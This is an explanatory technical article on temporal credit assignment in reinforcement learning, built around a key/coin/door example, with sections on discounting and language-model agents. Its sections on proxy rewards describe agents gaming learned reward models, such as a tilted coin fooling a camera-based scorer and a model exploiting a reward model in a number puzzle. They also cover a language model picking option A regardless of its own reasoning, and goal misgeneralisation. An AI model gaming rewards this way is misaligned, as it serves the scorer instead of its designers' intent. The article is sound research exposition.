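# Temporal credit assignment under long reward delays in reinforcement learning

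## Delayed reward and the problem of assigning credit

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called a reward, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Nobody tells it which action would have been right. This is a minor problem when the reward immediately follows the action that earned it. Often, though, the reward arrives late, after many other actions, and the program has to work out how much each past action contributed to it. Researchers call this problem temporal credit assignment.

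Mistakes in credit assignment can look a lot like learning. A program may favour whatever happened just before the reward, or whatever brought a small reward sooner, and neglect the early decision that the reward depended on. Several of the standard remedies replace the late reward with an earlier signal learned from data. This can help a great deal, but it also gives the program a new target, which may not be quite what the designers wanted.

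### The basic vocabulary

The program is the agent, and whatever it acts on is its environment. At each time step $t$ the environment is in some state $s_t$, a description of the situation that includes everything relevant to what comes next (in chess, roughly the board and whose move it is). The agent takes an action $a_t$, receives a reward $r_t$, and finds itself in a new state. An episode is one complete run of this, from the first state to the last:

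$$s_0, a_0, r_0, \; s_1, a_1, r_1, \; \dots, \; s_T, a_T, r_T$$

The agent chooses actions according to its policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, which is the probability that it takes action $a$ in state $s$. It learns by changing this policy.

The return is the sum of the rewards from a given step to the end of the episode:

$$G_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_T$$

Many algorithms also shrink later rewards by a discount factor, but for now every reward counts in full.

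The return of any one episode is partly luck, so the theory works with averages. The value function $V$ gives the average return from a state onwards, provided the agent keeps to its policy:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\,G_t \mid s_t = s\,]$$

The action-value $Q$ is the same average for an agent that takes a particular action first and follows its policy afterwards:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\,G_t \mid s_t = s,\, a_t = a\,]$$

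Values, as Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023) put it in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, turn a signal that depends on the future into one that depends only on the present. Subtracting one from the other gives the advantage, which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average action in the same state:

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

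Finally, suppose the policy has adjustable parameters $\theta$, such as the weights of a neural network, and write $J(\theta)$ for the expected return of a whole episode. The policy gradient is the direction in which a small change of $\theta$ raises $J$ fastest:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t A^\pi(s_t,a_t)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

The second factor in the sum points towards parameters that make $a_t$ more likely. The advantage scales the update and determines whether it makes the action more or less likely. Nobody knows the true advantage, so a learning algorithm uses an estimate, and this estimate is the credit the action receives during learning.

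### A key, a coin and a door

In a small example, an agent takes either a key or a coin at step 0. The coin gives an immediate reward of 1 and the key gives 0. The agent then spends 200 steps picking apples, and each apple gives a random reward with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, regardless of which item the agent took. After the last apple, the agent passes a porch and reaches a door, which gives a reward of 5 if the agent holds the key and 0 otherwise.

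Suppose the agent's policy is to take each item half the time. The apples average out to nothing, so at step 0:

$$Q(\text{key}) = 0 + 200 \times 0 + 5 = 5$$
$$Q(\text{coin}) = 1 + 200 \times 0 + 0 = 1$$
$$V = \tfrac12 \times 5 + \tfrac12 \times 1 = 3$$

The key's advantage is therefore $5 - 3 = 2$, and the coin's is $1 - 3 = -2$. These are averages, and the returns of single episodes can be quite different. If the agent takes the key and the apples total −9, the return is −4. If it takes the coin and the apples total 6, the return is 7. Neither total would be unusual over 200 apples.

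The policy gradient can be worked by hand here. Let a single parameter $\theta$ set the probability of taking the key, $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, and start at $\theta = 0$, where $p$ is one half. The derivative of $\log \pi$ is then $\tfrac12$ for the key and $-\tfrac12$ for the coin, so the gradient is

$$\tfrac12 \times 2 \times \tfrac12 \; + \; \tfrac12 \times (-2) \times (-\tfrac12) = 1$$

The result is positive, so the update favours the key. A step of size 0.1 raises $p$ from 0.5 to about 0.525. A learner that ignored the door would value the key at 0 and the coin at 1, with advantages of $-\tfrac12$ and $+\tfrac12$, and the same formula would give $-\tfrac14$. It would steadily learn to take the coin because its credits are wrong, even though its update rule is correct.

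The coin is a *near payoff*, a smaller reward that arrives soon after an action and competes with a larger, later one. Barto (1995) warned in *Adaptive Critics and the Basal Ganglia* that acting only for immediate reward can disrupt or even rule out better reward later. In the example, every agent that takes the coin gives up the later reward of 5. The coin is still worth 1, and a learner goes wrong only by ranking it above the key.

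The porch is a *near predictor*, an event that tends to precede the reward without causing it. The agent crosses the porch just before receiving the final reward, whether that is 5 or 0, and nothing it does there affects which one it gets. From step 1 until the door, the expected future reward is 5 if the agent has the key and 0 if it doesn't, however the apples turn out, so neither the apples nor the porch should get credit for the 5.

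Pignatelli and colleagues use an even simpler example of the same kind, in which the agent makes a choice in every state but only the first choice determines whether it gets the reward. An agent that chooses correctly at the start behaves optimally whatever it does afterwards, so all its later actions are part of optimal behaviour even though none of them contributed to the reward. They therefore regard finding a good policy as less demanding than assigning credit correctly, since an agent can behave optimally without any record of which of its actions mattered.

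The advantage also depends on the current policy. If the agent takes the key 90% of the time, $V$ rises to 4.6 and the key's advantage falls from 2 to 0.4, though the door still gives a reward of 5. The difference between the two actions, $Q(\text{key}) - Q(\text{coin}) = 4$, does not change. A small advantage may just mean that the agent already chooses the better action nearly every time.

### Where the term comes from

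The problem is about as old as research on learning machines. Pignatelli and colleagues trace it to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, who raised it in 1961. A program that plays chess or checkers receives only a win or a loss at the end of the game, but, in Minsky's words, "each ultimate success is associated with a vast number of internal decisions". He considered sharing the credit equally, so that each of a million decisions gets a millionth. He thought this would work only where the decisions are more or less independent of each other, and that machines built this way would be correspondingly weak at solving problems. The example of the key and the coin supports his view, because splitting the door's reward of 5 equally over some 200 steps gives each about 0.025, and the key gets no more credit than any of the apples.

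Richard Sutton used the word "temporal" in the title of his doctoral thesis at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, *Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (1984). His collaborator Andrew Barto later explained that learning would be simple if life were a series of separate trials, each with one action and feedback on that action alone. But actions have delayed as well as immediate consequences, and the feedback at any moment generally reflects everything the learner has done so far. Barto credits Sutton with the learning rule behind one solution, the adaptive critic, which learns to predict future reward and uses its predictions to give the agent immediate feedback. Barto, Sutton and Charles Anderson used an adaptive critic in 1983 in a system that learned to balance a pole on a moving cart.

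The word "temporal" also distinguishes assigning credit to actions spread out over time from structural credit assignment, which assigns credit to parts inside the learner. An example of the structural problem is deciding which of a neural network's weights to blame for a bad output.

Researchers agree fairly well on what credit means informally, but much less on how to define it mathematically. Pignatelli and colleagues therefore define the problem in a general form. An *assignment* is any function that takes a context (such as the current state), an action and a goal, and returns a measure of how much the action influences the goal. The credit assignment problem is then to approximate the chosen function from experience. Action-values and advantages both fit this definition, as do many measures that work backward from the outcome.

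The choice among them involves a trade-off. The survey describes action-values as comparatively easy to learn, because they capture a statistical correlation between actions and outcomes, but brittle when the environment suddenly changes. Measures of causal influence hold up better under change but are much harder to obtain from data. In the key example, the agent picks its item at random, as a clinical trial assigns treatments, so the average difference in return between key episodes and coin episodes is also the causal effect of the choice. Later in an episode, a correlation may not reflect a causal effect. For example, crossing the porch with the key in hand always goes together with a reward of 5.

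### Two problems that delay resembles

One of these is exploration, the problem of finding good behaviour in the first place. In *On structural and temporal credit assignment in reinforcement learning*, Tavakoli writes that exploration concerns an agent's ability to discover useful experiences, while credit assignment concerns its ability to incorporate the experiences it has discovered. An agent that never picks up the key has an exploration problem, because no method of assigning credit can reveal a reward it has never received. The agent with the half-and-half policy doesn't have this problem. It opens the door with the key in half of its episodes, on average, so its records contain all the evidence it needs. It still has to connect the reward of 5 with something it did 200 steps earlier.

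The two interact, and Tavakoli calls them interdependent. If the learner gives the coin too much credit, it takes the key less often and so has fewer chances to find out that it was wrong. By the time the key's probability is down to 1%, the agent takes it only about once in a hundred episodes, so the mistake about credit has also left the agent short of experience with the key.

The other problem is sparsity. Rewards are sparse when few steps give one, and delayed when many steps separate them from the actions that caused them. People often mention the two together, but either can occur without the other.

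Rewards can be sparse without being delayed. For example, a machine might have 10,000 buttons, one of which gives a reward of 1 as soon as the agent presses it, while the others give nothing. The only difficulty is exploration, because the agent may go thousands of presses without a reward, but when one comes, it is clear which press produced it.

In the example with the key, rewards are delayed but not sparse. The apples give small positive or negative rewards at nearly every step, while the reward that matters comes about 200 steps after the decision that led to it. The frequent rewards make the problem harder. If the apples were removed and the agent just walked for 200 steps, rewards would be far sparser and the delay would be the same, but the problem would be much easier. An episode with the key would return exactly 5 and one with the coin exactly 1, so two episodes would be enough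 to rank the items. Good performance with sparse rewards therefore does not establish that a method can handle delay.

### How long the delays are for language-model agents

For language models, the delay has grown along with the tasks. Developers now train them with reinforcement learning on problems where the only signal is an outcome reward, given at the end of an episode for its result, such as a correct final answer. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment for language models, gives typical episode lengths. A written solution to a mathematics problem runs from about 500 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) to 30,000 or more for hard competition problems. An agent that browses the web or repairs software takes from 10 to more than 100 turns per episode, each consisting of a response from the model and a reaction from the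 environment. These episodes often total 100,000 to 500,000 tokens, sometimes more. In one software-engineering set-up that Zhang cites, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens.

That delay is shorter than the 200 steps of the key example if each turn counts as an action, but about 650 times longer if each token does. Zhang treats the problem as one of determining both which turn was critical and which tokens within that turn mattered.

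Some widely used training methods address neither question. They compute one advantage for the whole episode and apply it to every token, which is the same as Minsky's equal share, up to a constant. Zhang considers this a crude approximation that works for shorter episodes. It becomes less informative as episodes get longer. If the agent makes one wrong tool call at turn 3 and dozens of good ones afterwards, and the task fails, all of them receive the same penalty.

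In principle, one can measure an action's effect directly by restoring the exact situation before it, running the rest of the episode once with the action and once with an alternative, and comparing the rewards over many repetitions. In the key example, this would recover the difference of 4 between key and coin. Zhang proves that the comparison is unbiased if both branches have the same later policy and conditions. The restoration has to be complete, however, and feeding the earlier text back into the model does not restore the state of a web page or a file system.

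Without such replays, it may be impossible to tell from the logs of past episodes even whether an action helped or hurt. In Zhang's counterexample, the agent's action, 0 or 1, always matches a hidden fact that the text leaves out, the fact is equally often 0 and 1, and every episode succeeds. In one case, action 0 would have failed wherever the agent took action 1, and either action would have worked elsewhere. Switching from action 0 to action 1 then raises the success rate by 50 percentage points. In the other case, action 1 would have failed wherever the agent took action 0, and either action would have worked elsewhere, so the same switch lowers the success rate by 50 percentage points. The logs are identical in both cases, so collecting more of them would not help.

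## Four reasons a learner may follow a stand-in for the reward

Suppose the agent in the key example keeps taking the coin. At least four explanations are possible, and someone who only watches the agent can't tell them apart. The reward may be wrong, so that taking the coin really does bring the most reward. The reward may be right, but the learner may give the key too little credit. The learner may be maximising a learned score that has replaced the reward. Or it may have learned to take whatever is on the left, where the key used to be.

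People often conflate these four reasons. For example, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists goal misgeneralisation, the usual name for the last one, among terms that are synonymous with reward hacking or close to it. But each reason needs a different fix, and fixing one generally doesn't fix the others.

### Near payoffs, near predictors and credit errors

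For an action $a$ in state $s$, let $N_k(s,a)$ be the expected reward from the action itself and the next $k$ steps. Action $b$ offers a *near payoff* in competition with $a$ if, for some $k$ much shorter than the full delay,

$$N_k(s,b) > N_k(s,a) \quad \text{but} \quad Q^\pi(s,b) < Q^\pi(s,a)$$

The coin fits this definition with $k = 0$.

An event is a *near predictor* if the reward is more likely soon after it than at other times, but causing or preventing the event, with everything else the same, would not change the expected return. If the house had a side entrance, an agent with the key could avoid the porch and still get the reward of 5.

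A *credit error* is the difference between the credit an action receives, $\hat A$, and its true advantage:

$$\varepsilon(s,a) = \hat A(s,a) - A^\pi(s,a)$$

Adding the same error to the value of every action in a state leaves the expected update unchanged, so only differences between errors matter. The key's true value is 4 more than the coin's, so the ranking reverses only if the coin's error exceeds the key's by more than 4. The learner that ignored the door made errors of −2.5 for the key and +2.5 for the coin, a difference of 5, so it ranked the coin above the key.

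### The outcome reward is wrong

Suppose someone sets the coin's reward to 10 by mistake. Then $Q(\text{coin}) = 10$ and $Q(\text{key}) = 5$, so taking the coin is the best policy for the reward the agent was given. All the agent's credits may be accurate, and more data or better credit assignment would only bring it to the coin sooner. Correcting the coin's reward to 1 and training again by the same method tests whether the mistaken reward was the cause.

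Sometimes the environment is at fault, for example when a bug lets the agent collect the same coin over and over. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes this from a flawed reward because the solution is to fix the bug, though it describes the boundary as fuzzy.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, offered what they call the first formal definition of the problem. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ under the true reward, and $J_2(\pi)$ its expected return under the proxy, the reward used in training. The two rewards are *hackable*, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

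$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

Moving from $\pi'$ to $\pi$ improves the proxy but makes the true result worse. Switching from always taking the key to always taking the coin does this when the coin is at 10, but not when it is at 3, because always taking the key is then better under both rewards.

Unhackable proxies are rare. Suppose a true reward and its proxy are unhackable, and neither gives every policy the same return. Then some policy is best under both, and another is worst under both. An agent can mix these two policies by choosing between them at random at the start of an episode. For any third policy, one mixture matches its true return and one matches its proxy return. If those mixtures differ, a mixture halfway between them beats the third policy on one reward and loses to it on the other, so the rewards would be hackable. The two mixtures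 must therefore be the same for any given policy, which means both rewards rank all policies identically. Skalse and colleagues prove a similar result for policies that cannot commit to a random choice at the start of an episode, but useful unhackable proxies always exist for a finite list of policies. They also stress that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking in practice, since the learner may never encounter the policies on which the two rewards disagree.

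The definition leaves out most of what makes delay difficult. It compares policies by their total expected return, so without discounting, a door 200 steps after the choice counts the same as a door one step after it. With discounting, both returns use the same discount factor. At a factor of 0.99, the door's reward of 5 is worth only about 0.7 at step 0, and the coin policy also has the higher return under the true reward. If the proxy is identical to the true reward, the two inequalities contradict each other, so the pair can never be hackable, however badly the learner assigns credit.

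### The credit goes to the wrong actions

Now suppose the rewards are correct, with 1 for the coin and 5 for the door, but the learner undervalues the key. Adding data is the natural test, although it removes only some credit errors.

Errors due to noise disappear as the learner averages over more episodes. If it compares one key episode with one coin episode, the difference between the apple totals has a standard deviation of 20, and the coin wrongly looks better about 42% of the time. With 100 episodes of each, this happens only about 2% of the time.

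Errors due to slow propagation also disappear. Suppose a critic keeps a separate value for each step and item, starts them all at zero, and updates each one from its prediction for the next step as the agent passes through. In the first key episode, the critic learns about the door's reward of 5 only at the door, and each later key episode carries this back one step. It takes about 200 key episodes to reach the original choice, and until then the coin's reward of 1 looks better than the key's estimated value of zero.

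The extra data must include plenty of episodes with each item, though, so the test should keep the policy at half and half.

Discounting causes an error that persists, because no amount of data changes the weight that the learner puts on the door. So does a critic that cannot tell certain states apart. Suppose the critic receives the number of apples so far but not the item in the agent's hand. Under the half-and-half policy it settles on 2.5 for every state between the choice and the door, the average of 5 and 0. If the learner values each action by its immediate reward plus this prediction, it gets

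$$\hat Q(\text{key}) = 0 + 2.5 = 2.5, \qquad \hat Q(\text{coin}) = 1 + 2.5 = 3.5$$

The coin still wins by 1 whether the learner trains for a thousand episodes or a billion. Changing the policy doesn't help either, since the prediction is the same for both items and cancels out. Giving the critic the missing information does help, as does using complete returns instead of its predictions. The error is persistent if the learner still prefers the coin after a great deal of balanced data, while replays from the starting state show the key ahead by 4.

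### A learned score replaces the reward

Suppose next that the designers train a model to predict the door's reward from an image taken by a camera on the porch, and give the agent the prediction instead of the real reward. In all the recorded episodes, the model correctly predicts 5 for a key and 0 for a coin. During training, the agent discovers that a coin held edge-on looks like a key in the camera image. It then gets 1 for the coin and a predicted 5 on the porch, for a total of 6, which is more than the 5 it gets with the key.

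One can test this by replacing the prediction with the door's actual reward. The tilted coin then earns only 1, and the agent has reason to go back to the key. More recordings of the old kind would not help, because the model already fits them perfectly. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes the same difficulty in reward models trained on human judgements. Even with unlimited, correctly labelled data, many models can fit the labels, and some of them are inaccurate outside that data. *(N,K)-Puzzle* (2024) reports an experiment in which a language model had to combine given numbers to reach a target. When it was trained against a learned reward model without the usual restraints, it soon stopped solving the puzzles. The reward model gave 3.3 to one answer that came to 22 instead of 24, while the true reward was 0.

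True returns would also fix the critic whose input omits the agent's item, since that critic's predictions are a surrogate signal too. That critic makes the learner wrongly rank the coin first on the original half-and-half data, whereas the camera model gives the right ranking there and fails only after the policy has changed to exploit it. Comparing the surrogate with true returns on the original episodes therefore distinguishes the two problems.

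### The behaviour attaches to the wrong feature

Finally, suppose the key always lies on the left during training and the coin on the right. The rewards are correct, and the learner uses complete returns from plenty of episodes. It properly credits reaching for the left-hand item, since that item is always the key. When someone swaps the items after training, the learner still reaches left and picks up the coin.

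A result by Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, shows how this can happen without any credit error. They treat the learner as a mixture of fixed policies with weights $w_i$ and expected rewards $r_i$. Training adjusts a number $\eta_i$ for each policy, and $w_i$ is proportional to $e^{\eta_i}$. Writing $\bar r$ for the average reward of the whole mixture, exact gradient ascent gives

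$$\frac{d\eta_i}{dt} = w_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

"Take the key" and "take the left-hand item" both earn 5 in training, so

$$\frac{d}{dt}(\eta_{\text{left}} - \eta_{\text{key}}) = (w_{\text{left}} - w_{\text{key}})(5 - \bar r)$$

If the left-hand rule starts with the larger weight, its lead grows while the average reward is below 5. Training thus strengthens whichever rule happened to start with the larger weight. Real networks are not mixtures of fixed policies, so this is only a possible mechanism.

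The test is to break the correlation after training, here by swapping the items with learning turned off. An agent with any of the other three problems would have taken the coin during training too.

| Explanation | Why the agent takes the coin | Outcome reward in training | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed outcome reward | The coin pays 10 by mistake | High | Correct the reward and retrain |
| Credit error | The key gets too little credit | Low | Add balanced data; if the error persists, change the discount or the critic |
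| Exploited surrogate | A tilted coin scores as a key | Low, with a high surrogate score | Replace the surrogate with true returns |
| Goal misgeneralisation | The coin now lies on the left | High | Swap the items after training |

### CoinRun and later experiments

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the best-known demonstration of goal misgeneralisation in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The only reward is 10, for reaching the coin. Training ran for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels, always with the coin at the far right, next to a wall. When they then put the coin in random places, the agents generally ran past it to the end of the level, still dodging the obstacles skilfully.

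In a second experiment, Langosco and colleagues varied the share of training levels in which the coin was placed randomly. Random placement in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the failures. Even agents trained without any such levels missed the coin less often than an agent that could not see it would have, so they had not ignored it completely.

They also tested whether the policy's mistake came from its critic. Across 950 images, the critic's value estimates were much higher near the end of a level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. But when the experimenters made the end wall passable, the agent went through it in all 114 episodes in which it reached the wall, although the critic's estimate typically peaked just before it. The policy and the critic had therefore learned different stand-ins, so correcting the critic might not have corrected the policy.

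Another of their games, Keys and Chests, is closer to the problem of delay. The agent collects keys but gets a reward only for opening chests, each of which uses up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so picking up any key deserved credit. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent went out of its way to collect keys it could never use. Langosco and colleagues suggest that keys became a stand-in for the reward partly because the agent came across them more often than it opened chests.

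Their formal definition requires the agent to act in a goal-directed way but receive low reward in the new environment. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that they do not define "low".

Later work makes the 2% figure look less reassuring. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained agents in three grid worlds while varying the share of levels that separated the real goal from the stand-in. With ordinary training, 1% was enough in one world, but the other two needed about 10%. They also tried methods that favour high-regret levels, where the agent falls furthest short of the best achievable return. These methods can find and repeat the rare informative levels, and they usually did better than ordinary training. In a version of Keys and Chests, though, one of them did worse because it estimated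 regret poorly.

It is hard to predict which feature an agent will follow. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, and it then chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time, favouring colour over shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) found that shape generally mattered more than colour across 108 maze agents. Preferences from a first round of training also persisted through a second round with a different goal.

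The same failure occurs in language models, even when the reward has almost no delay. Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, trained models on 1,266 multiple-choice mathematics questions whose correct answer was always option A. On 135 new questions with shuffled answers, Llama 3.1-8B chose A 94% of the time and got 31% right, compared with 82% after training with shuffled answers. Larger Qwen2.5 models mostly did not develop this failure. Some of the affected models still worked out the right number but chose A anyway. It is unclear how often this happened. For Qwen2.5-3B, a language model acting as judge found it in 66% of answers, while a simpler check of the final number found it in 19%. Another 200 training steps on shuffled questions corrected the failure in some models but not others.

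### A hard case: chopping down the forest

The explanations can also overlap. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes Tree Gridworld, an environment in which an agent gets a reward for every tree it chops. Trees grow back faster when more are standing, and hardly at all when none are. The agent learns continuously, and nobody resets the environment. At first the agent is clumsy, and there are usually about ten trees. As it improves, its reward rises until it has cleared almost the whole forest, and then it earns almost nothing for a long time. Eventually it learns to leave enough trees standing.

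Shah and colleagues count this as goal misgeneralisation. Until its reward peaked, the agent always did better by chopping faster, so its experience fitted both "chop as fast as possible" and "chop sustainably". But felling the last few trees also brings reward now and reduces regrowth later, and a learner that overrates the immediate reward makes a credit error. The agent did recover with more data, as expected if the cause was a credit error that more data corrects. However, the recovery doesn't show which explanation is right, because the new data came from a nearly bare forest, where chopping faster no longer went with higher reward.

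A sharper test would be to stop the learner at various points, restore states with two or three trees left, and compare the credit it gives to chopping and to waiting with the long-run reward from each. Before the learner had seen a sparse forest, it could only carry over a habit from dense ones, where chopping was the right thing to do, so that part of its behaviour looks like goal misgeneralisation. If it went on overrating chopping after it had begun to gather data from sparse forests, that part was credit error. The recovery rules out a discount so steep that clearing the forest was the best policy, since more data would not have changed which policy was best.

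Shah and colleagues also ran a version in which a forest with no trees never grows back. The agent again cut down every tree. This left it nothing more to learn from, so a mistake that more data might have corrected became permanent.

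## Discounting and the preference for earlier rewards

A learner can predict everything correctly and still take the coin, if the quantity it predicts gives too little weight to the door. Most reinforcement learning algorithms don't maximise the plain sum of rewards. They multiply each reward by a discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay:

$$G_t^\gamma = r_t + \gamma\, r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

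At $\gamma = 1$ the discounted return equals the ordinary return, and at $\gamma = 0$ it includes only the immediate reward. For values of $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, a reward is worth less the later it comes.

### When the smaller reward wins

Suppose an agent must choose between a reward $r$ now and a larger reward $R$ after $D$ steps. The later reward is worth $\gamma^D R$ today, so the learner prefers the earlier one whenever $\gamma^D R < r$. Taking logarithms and solving for $D$ gives

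$$D > D^* = \frac{\ln(R/r)}{\ln(1/\gamma)}$$

If the larger reward is delayed by more than $D^*$ steps, a discounting agent prefers the smaller, earlier one. In the key example, the smaller reward is $r = 1$, the larger is $R = 5$ and the delay is $D = 200$ steps. The apples add zero to the expected return at any discount factor.

| $\gamma$ | Value of the door at step 0 | $D^*$ in steps | Preferred item |
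|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | almost 0 | 15 | Coin |
| 0.99 | 0.67 | 160 | Coin |
| 0.992 | 1.00 | 200 | Nearly a tie |
| 0.995 | 1.83 | 321 | Key |
| 0.999 | 4.09 | 1,609 | Key |

The preference switches at $\gamma = (1/5)^{1/200}$, or about 0.992. Both 0.99 and 0.999 look like patient settings, but they produce opposite behaviour.

Making the door's reward bigger has little effect on $D^*$, which grows only with the logarithm of the ratio. At $\gamma = 0.99$, doubling the reward adds 69 steps. A door 1,000 steps away would need a reward of more than 23,000 for the agent to prefer it to a coin worth 1.

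Even a perfect learner with unlimited data takes the coin at $\gamma = 0.99$. Its policy gradient at the half-and-half policy is about −0.08, compared with 1 without discounting. This is a credit error when judged by the undiscounted return. Discounting lowers the key's value by 4.33 and leaves the coin's unchanged, which reverses their ranking because the key was worth only 4 more than the coin.

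Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, give a small example in which one action brings an immediate reward of 1 and the other leads to a reward of 2 two steps later. At $\gamma = \tfrac12$, the later reward is worth only $\tfrac12$. Under exact expected updates, with no sampling noise, the probability of choosing the smaller reward rises towards 1. The learner therefore approaches the policy that maximizes the discounted return, even though that policy has the lowest possible total reward.

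If the designers care about total reward, the discounted return can therefore be a hackable proxy in the sense of Skalse and colleagues. At $\gamma = 0.99$, switching from always taking the key to always taking the coin raises the discounted return from 0.67 to 1 and lowers the total from 5 to 1. The designers introduced this proxy when they chose $\gamma$, even though the rewards contain no mistake and no learned model has replaced them.

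### The effective horizon

The weights in the discounted return add up to

$$1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}$$

This sum is the effective horizon, which is 100 steps at $\gamma = 0.99$ and 1,000 steps at 0.999. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) mentions tree-search planners that use this horizon as their search depth, looking ahead $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps.

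A learner that uses the discounted return itself still gives some weight to rewards beyond the effective horizon. A reward exactly one horizon away keeps about 37% of its weight. When $\gamma$ is close to 1, $\ln(1/\gamma)$ is close to $1-\gamma$, so $D^*$ is roughly $\ln(R/r)$ times the effective horizon. For a reward five times as large as its competitor, that is about 1.6 horizons. At the switching value of $\gamma = 0.992$, the effective horizon is about 125 steps, although the door is 200 steps away.

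The same sum puts an upper limit on the discounted total of an endless series of costs. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026) gives an example in which an agent starts at position 0 on a line and has to reach position 5. The five steps cost 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, for a total of 15, while staying at 0 costs 1 per step forever. Without discounting, the agent should go. At $\gamma = 0.9$, staying forever costs only 10 and the trip costs about 11.4, so the optimal discounted policy is never to set off. The trip has the lower discounted cost only when $\gamma$ exceeds about 0.92. The agent puts off the trip's costs indefinitely, even though there is no smaller reward to collect instead.

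### Gamma as a goal and gamma as a training device

Whether the preference for the coin is a mistake depends on why the designers chose that value of $\gamma$. Discounting by $\gamma$ gives the same expected return as leaving rewards undiscounted but ending the episode with probability $1-\gamma$ after each step. If the house had a 1% chance of collapsing at every step, the agent would reach the door only 13% of the time, so the key would be worth 0.67 on average and taking the coin would be the right decision. Designers might have other reasons to want an agent to give distant rewards less weight, such as guarding against long schemes to exploit a flawed reward.

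More often, the designers care about the total and set $\gamma$ below 1 because it makes learning easier. Nota and Thomas think the discounted objective corresponds to few real-world tasks, and *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) makes much the same point about tasks that come in episodes. A simple way to find out which role $\gamma$ has is to ask what the designers would do with an agent that had a higher total but a lower discounted return. If they would prefer that agent, $\gamma$ is a training device, and its effect on the agent's choices is a side effect. (The parameter $\lambda$, which often appears next to $\gamma$ in descriptions of algorithms, controls how far a learner relies on a critic's predictions rather than on observed rewards.)

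Jiang and colleagues make this distinction explicit. Their *evaluation* discount factor, $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$, is part of the problem and determines how good a policy is. The *guidance* discount factor, $\gamma$, is a setting of the algorithm and need not equal $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$.

### Why a shorter horizon can help

Jiang and colleagues consider an agent that estimates a model of its environment from data, computes the best policy for that model, and uses that policy in the real environment. If the model were perfect, the only reason to plan with a smaller $\gamma$ would be to save computation. When the model is imperfect, a smaller $\gamma$ can also reduce overfitting, in which the agent chooses a policy that fits chance patterns in a small sample.

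Their explanation is that $\gamma$ controls how many policies could be optimal. Suppose the rewards are fixed, but the agent doesn't know where its actions lead. At $\gamma = 0$, only one policy can be optimal, the one that takes the largest immediate reward in each state (assuming no ties). As $\gamma$ rises, more policies become optimal in some possible environment, and those that already were remain so. In a problem with 10 states and 2 actions, the number grows from 1 to at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies. With more candidates and the same data, a bad policy is more likely to look good by chance.

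They prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the loss from planning this way is at most

$$\frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}}-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_{\text{eval}})(1-\gamma)}\,R_{\max} \;+\; \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{2\,|S|\,|A|\,|\Pi_\gamma|}{\delta}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of samples for each state and action, $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $|\Pi_\gamma|$ is the number of candidate policies. The left-hand term bounds the loss from short-sighted planning and is zero when $\gamma = \gamma_{\text{eval}}$. The right-hand term bounds the loss from an inaccurate model. It grows with $\gamma$ and shrinks with more data, so an intermediate $\gamma$ tends to give the best bound. With more data, the best $\gamma$ tends to be larger.

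Their experiments support this. They generated 1,000 random problems with 10 states and 2 actions and set $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$ to 0.99. As the guidance factor rose, policies kept improving on the estimated model, but in the real environment they improved at first and then got worse. The best guidance factor for the real environment increased as the number of samples per state and action went from 2 to 20.

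These random problems favor short horizons, however, because rewards are everywhere and the next state is always partly random, so the effects of an action tend to fade quickly. None of them has anything like a door 200 steps away. *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lefebvre and Durand, 2025) relates the loss from using a short horizon to how much actions affect the next state and how much states differ in value. If actions don't affect later states, an agent that looks only at immediate reward loses nothing. This could be true of a product recommendation system if today's recommendation doesn't affect how tomorrow's turns out. In the key example, the first action determines whether the agent holds the key for the rest of the episode, which is worth 5. Lefebvre and Durand's results also suggest that short horizons may suit agents that observe only part of the state.

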